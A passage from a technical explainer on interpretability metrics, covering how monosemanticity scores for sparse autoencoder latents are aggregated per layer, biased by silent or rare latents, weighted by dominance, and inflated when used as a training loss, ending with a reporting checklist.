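| Two similarity scores rank units differently | Different firing sets, weights or encoders | Probably an error in at least one score |
| Low purity, good explanation | An explanation that lists several concepts | Different questions |
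| Separate firing sets, similar effects | Possible sharding | Different questions |
| Coherent firing set, several effects | Absorption, or a role that depends on context | Different questions |
| Mixed firing set, one effect | An abstract function | Different questions |

Averaging the scores doesn't resolve either kind of disagreement. The mean of purity and coverage is 0.60 for Unit A and 0.625 for Unit C, which makes two very different units look nearly the same.

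## From unit scores to a claim about a whole layer

To say that one layer is more monosemantic than another, a researcher has to combine thousands of unit scores into one number per layer. The choice of method can change which layer ranks higher.

### Four summaries of a layer

The mean counts every unit equally, and the median is the score of the middle unit. The maximum is the score of the layer's best unit. The share above a cut-off, such as a purity of 0.9, is the fraction of units that are good enough for some purpose.

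Units that never fire affect each summary differently. The table shows this for a layer of the three invented units, scored by purity on the four topics, with two silent units added.

| Silent units | Mean | Median | Best | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Scored 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Scored 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 60% |

The best unit stays the same in all three rows, while the median ranges from 0.25 to 1.00. If more than half of a layer's units were silent and scored 0, its median would be 0 regardless of the other units' scores.

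Whether a unit counts as silent depends on the sample. In a benchmark of more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that hardly any latents stayed silent throughout 122,000 tokens. When they counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 1,000, the average share of dead latents was between 19% and 50%, depending on the group of SAEs. Another of their analyses used only about 12,000 tokens. A latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens has an 89% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, compared with 30% in a sample of 122,000.

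### The best latent and the rest

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs of six widths on CLIP. These are the MonoSemanticity scores (the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, weighted by activation) for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer:

| Width relative to the layer | Latents | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
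| 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The widest SAE has the highest-scoring latent but the lowest mean score. The main table reports only the best latent, but a plot shows the scores of all latents in descending order. As the SAE gets wider, this curve shifts up until the SAE is four times as wide as the layer, then shifts down, and at the largest widths it is below the curve for the narrowest SAE. The number of latents above any cut-off still grows with width, even where their share of all latents falls. A wide SAE may therefore suit someone looking for one good latent, but not someone who has to interpret whichever latents are active.

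The best score would tend to rise with width even if the latents were no better on average. If one latent in 10,000 scores above 0.95 at every width, an SAE with 768 latents has a 7% chance of containing at least one, and an SAE with 49,152 latents has a 99% chance.

Near-duplicate photographs could also give a very rare latent a perfect score, and the worst scores show that the widest SAEs do contain very rare latents. If a latent fires equally on n images, the sum of their embeddings has a squared length of n + n(n − 1)s̄, where s̄ is the average similarity between different images. A squared length can't be negative, so

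s̄ ≥ −1/(n − 1)

A score of −0.12 is therefore possible only if n is at most nine. (If the activations are unequal, the latent may fire on more images, but only a few can carry most of the weight.)

Perfect scores and very rare latents also occur in the same SAEs. Pach and colleagues report results for 60 SAEs of two types, on five layers. In all 12 SAEs with a best score of 1.00, the worst score was −0.10 or lower, which implies a latent that effectively fires on 11 images or fewer. Only two of the other 48 SAEs had a worst score that low. The paper's examples of high-scoring latents, for close-ups of koalas and for hockey, score 0.9. A score of 1.00 requires images with almost identical embeddings, so it probably reflects near-duplicate photographs rather than an unusually clean concept. A best-unit score should cover only latents that fire on some minimum number of images, say 50, and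 researchers should recompute the top latent's score on new images.

A layer's mean score can also rise because the SAE reproduces less of the original activity. With one active latent per image, the mean was 0.37, but the SAE reproduced only 31% of the variance in CLIP's activations. With 50 active latents, the mean was 0.07 and the SAE reproduced 75%. (The researchers say these SAEs are 16 times as wide as the layer, but every figure for 20 active latents matches the SAE of the layer's own width.) Zhang and Wang found a similar trade-off across 246 language-model SAEs, where explanation scores correlated at −0.66 with how well the SAE preserved the model's performance.

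### Weighting latents by dominance

All four summaries count each unit once, however much of the layer's activation it supplies. The alternative is a mean that weights each unit by its share of the total activation. In the invented layer, unit C supplies 90% of that total, so weighting lowers the mean purity from 0.62 to 0.29.

Activation is very uneven in real SAEs too. In the median SAE of Zhang and Wang's benchmark, 3.3% of the latents supplied half of the total activation. They therefore tested whether the most dominant latents score differently from the rest. They sampled up to 80 latents per SAE, 20 from each dominance quartile, and scored them with DAME's test of ranking by activation strength.

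The judge correctly answered an average of 61.8% of the 20 questions per latent for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, or 12.4 and 12.8 questions. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of SAEs. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸), but it is small (Cohen's d = −0.278). The result may not cover the whole benchmark, since the 28,000 latents sampled are enough for only about 350 SAEs at 80 each.

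The 65.2% is also rough. With 20 dominant latents per SAE, the randomness of the questions alone gives each SAE's gap a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap.

The gap depends strongly on the type of SAE. A negative gap in the table means the dominant latents scored lower. The last column gives the median number of active latents as a percentage of the layer's dimensions.

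| Type of SAE | Gap, in points | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (fixed number active per batch) | −5.9 | 5% |
| TopK (fixed number active per input) | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 | 5% |
| P-anneal (sparsity penalty changes during training) | −3.2 | 21% |
| Ordinary | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each latent) | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated (separate steps for whether and how strongly a latent fires) | +1.7 | 127% |

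The last two differences are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that their training settings left these SAEs with too many active latents for any one latent to dominate, and the trend in the table fits this explanation. When they controlled sparsity on artificial data, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs had a significant deficit, but only three of the 15 Gated SAEs did.

Some models are exceptions too. In the SAEs the researchers trained on GPT-2 small, dominant latents scored 2.7 points higher than the rest. In larger Qwen3 models, 42% to 50% of SAEs showed a deficit, about as many as would be expected with no effect, compared with 75% for Gemma 2 9B.

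"The rest" covers only part of the dictionary, because the researchers left out latents that fired in fewer than 80 sequences. They typically used 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so a latent had to fire in at least 5% of them to be included. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and 40 active on each token, the average latent would fire in about 16 sequences. The comparison is therefore among fairly common latents, and we can learn little from it about rare ones.

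Dominant latents fire more often than others, but this doesn't explain the gap, which was 2.1 points when the researchers compared latents with similar firing rates. However, the gap may depend on which test is used. On two SAEs with large deficits (11.8 and 9.5 points), a yes-or-no test of the same latents found no deficit. The strength of a dominant latent's activation may be harder to predict from a sentence, which wouldn't mean that the latent has more meanings.

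Zhang and Wang avoided that problem by training 210 SAEs on artificial data built from 128 known concepts. They measured each latent's purity for its best concept, corrected for chance. Dominant latents scored lower on average at all six widths, by 0.010 to 0.024. The sign test result (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²) implies that they scored lower in roughly three-quarters of the SAEs. But latents in both groups were very impure, scoring only about 0.1.

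On 105 of the same SAEs, dominant latents also had a higher average correlation with their best single concept (0.447, compared with 0.273 for other latents). Their correlation with the best "either of two concepts" target was higher still, at 0.616 compared with 0.363. This is consistent with dominant latents responding to more instances of a concept but also to a second concept.

So the evidence for a general deficit is moderate, and weighting usually changes little. In the median SAE, about a quarter of the latents supply 90% of the activation. If the dominant quarter has that weight, the average score falls from 63.5% to 62.0%. But the effect can be large in a particular SAE. In the one with the widest gap, dominant latents scored 50.5% and the others 70.1%, so the same weighting lowers the average from 65% to 52%. (Some of that gap is probably noise, since it is the largest of several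 hundred.)

The weighted mean suits tracing a model's computation, where the dominant latents come up constantly, but not monitoring a rare topic, because a latent for that topic would have almost no weight.

### Training on a score

A summary score can also become a training objective. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did this with MonoLoss, which adds a term to the usual training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × (1 − average MonoSemanticity score)

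The average covers the latents active in the current batch, and λ sets the strength of the term. The target score rose in nearly every configuration. For a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, it rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance the SAE reproduced fell by less than one percentage point.

This alone would be weak evidence, since training raised the quantity it was designed to raise. The researchers therefore also measured class purity on ImageNet, using labels that the loss doesn't contain:

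| Model that supplied the activations | BatchTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.144 → 0.462 | 0.159 → 0.251 | 0.208 → 0.446 | 0.002 → 0.007 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.233 → 0.326 | 0.340 → 0.416 | 0.249 → 0.337 | 0.037 → 0.077 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.152 → 0.723 | 0.128 → 0.431 | 0.287 → 0.609 | 0.002 → 0.004 |

Purity rose in all 12 cases. The largest gain, from 0.152 to 0.723, was for the supervised ViT, but it is weaker evidence than the gain for CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The supervised ViT learned from class labels, so it probably gives images of the same class similar embeddings. If those embeddings also supply the similarities in MonoLoss, the loss comes close to rewarding class purity directly. Reconstruction also worsened most for the supervised ViT.

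Purity and the target score also share a weakness, because both can rise when a latent fires on fewer images. A latent that fires on two unrelated images already has a purity of 0.5. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a latent with a purity of 0.72 can fire on at most 69 of the 50,000 images.

The way purity is averaged therefore matters a lot. In the TopK SAEs, each image activates 64 latents, for 3.2 million firings in total. Each of the 8,192 latents can fire on at most 50 images of its main class, so at most 409,600 firings can be on a latent's main class. Purity averaged over firings therefore can't exceed 0.13, with or without MonoLoss, but purity averaged over latents reached 0.431 for the supervised ViT. Narrow latents dominate the average over latents, although broad latents do most of the firing.

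An independent score is most useful if it doesn't share the first score's encoder, firing sets or labels. Several results would suggest that only the proxy had improved:

- **The gain disappears with a different encoder or new images.** When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues first used MonoLoss to fine-tune image classifiers, the models overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. The researchers fixed this by adding a layer before the classifier's output.
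- **Coverage falls.** In a classifier for ten kinds of object, one unit fired on 2,837 images, including frogs, ships and airplanes. The unit with the same rank after training with MonoLoss fired only on horses, but on just 73 images. The test set contains 1,000 horses, so the unit would miss at least 92% of them.
- **Latents fall silent.** MonoLoss ignores latents that fire on fewer than two images in a batch, so silencing a bad latent can raise the average. With λ at several times the value used for the main results, nearly 40% of the latents for SigLIP2 had a score of zero.
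- **Interventions become no more specific.** If changing a latent still affects as many other concepts as before, its inputs may have become more alike without any change in its role.

A proxy can also correlate well with monosemanticity scores overall but fail to identify the highest-scoring SAEs. Zhang and Wang combined sparsity, dead latents and reconstruction error into a single ranking, to use as a proxy for monosemanticity during training. The ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the scores of dominant latents, but the top ten SAEs by each measure had only one or two in common.

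### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one unit and how many there are. For an SAE, also its sparsity and reconstruction error |
| Inputs | The dataset, its size, and whether the units or the labels came from the same data |
| Threshold | When a unit counts as firing, and how often it must fire to be included |
| Labels | The concept list and its level of detail, or whatever replaces it (an encoder, or an explainer and a judge) |
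| Normalisation | How the scorer rescales activations and corrects for chance |
| Baseline | The scores of the original neurons, of units that fire at random, and of an untrained network |
| Aggregation | The mean and at least one other summary, the weights, and the treatment of silent and rare units |
| A different kind of score | One that shares as few of these choices as possible, preferably an intervention |

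For example, the claim "MonoLoss makes CLIP's latents more monosemantic" could become "In a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active per image, MonoLoss raised mean class purity from 0.159 to 0.251 on the ImageNet validation images, counting any activation above zero as a firing and excluding silent latents." A full report would add the number of silent latents, the purity expected by chance, the average purity weighted by firings, and the effect of changing the latents.
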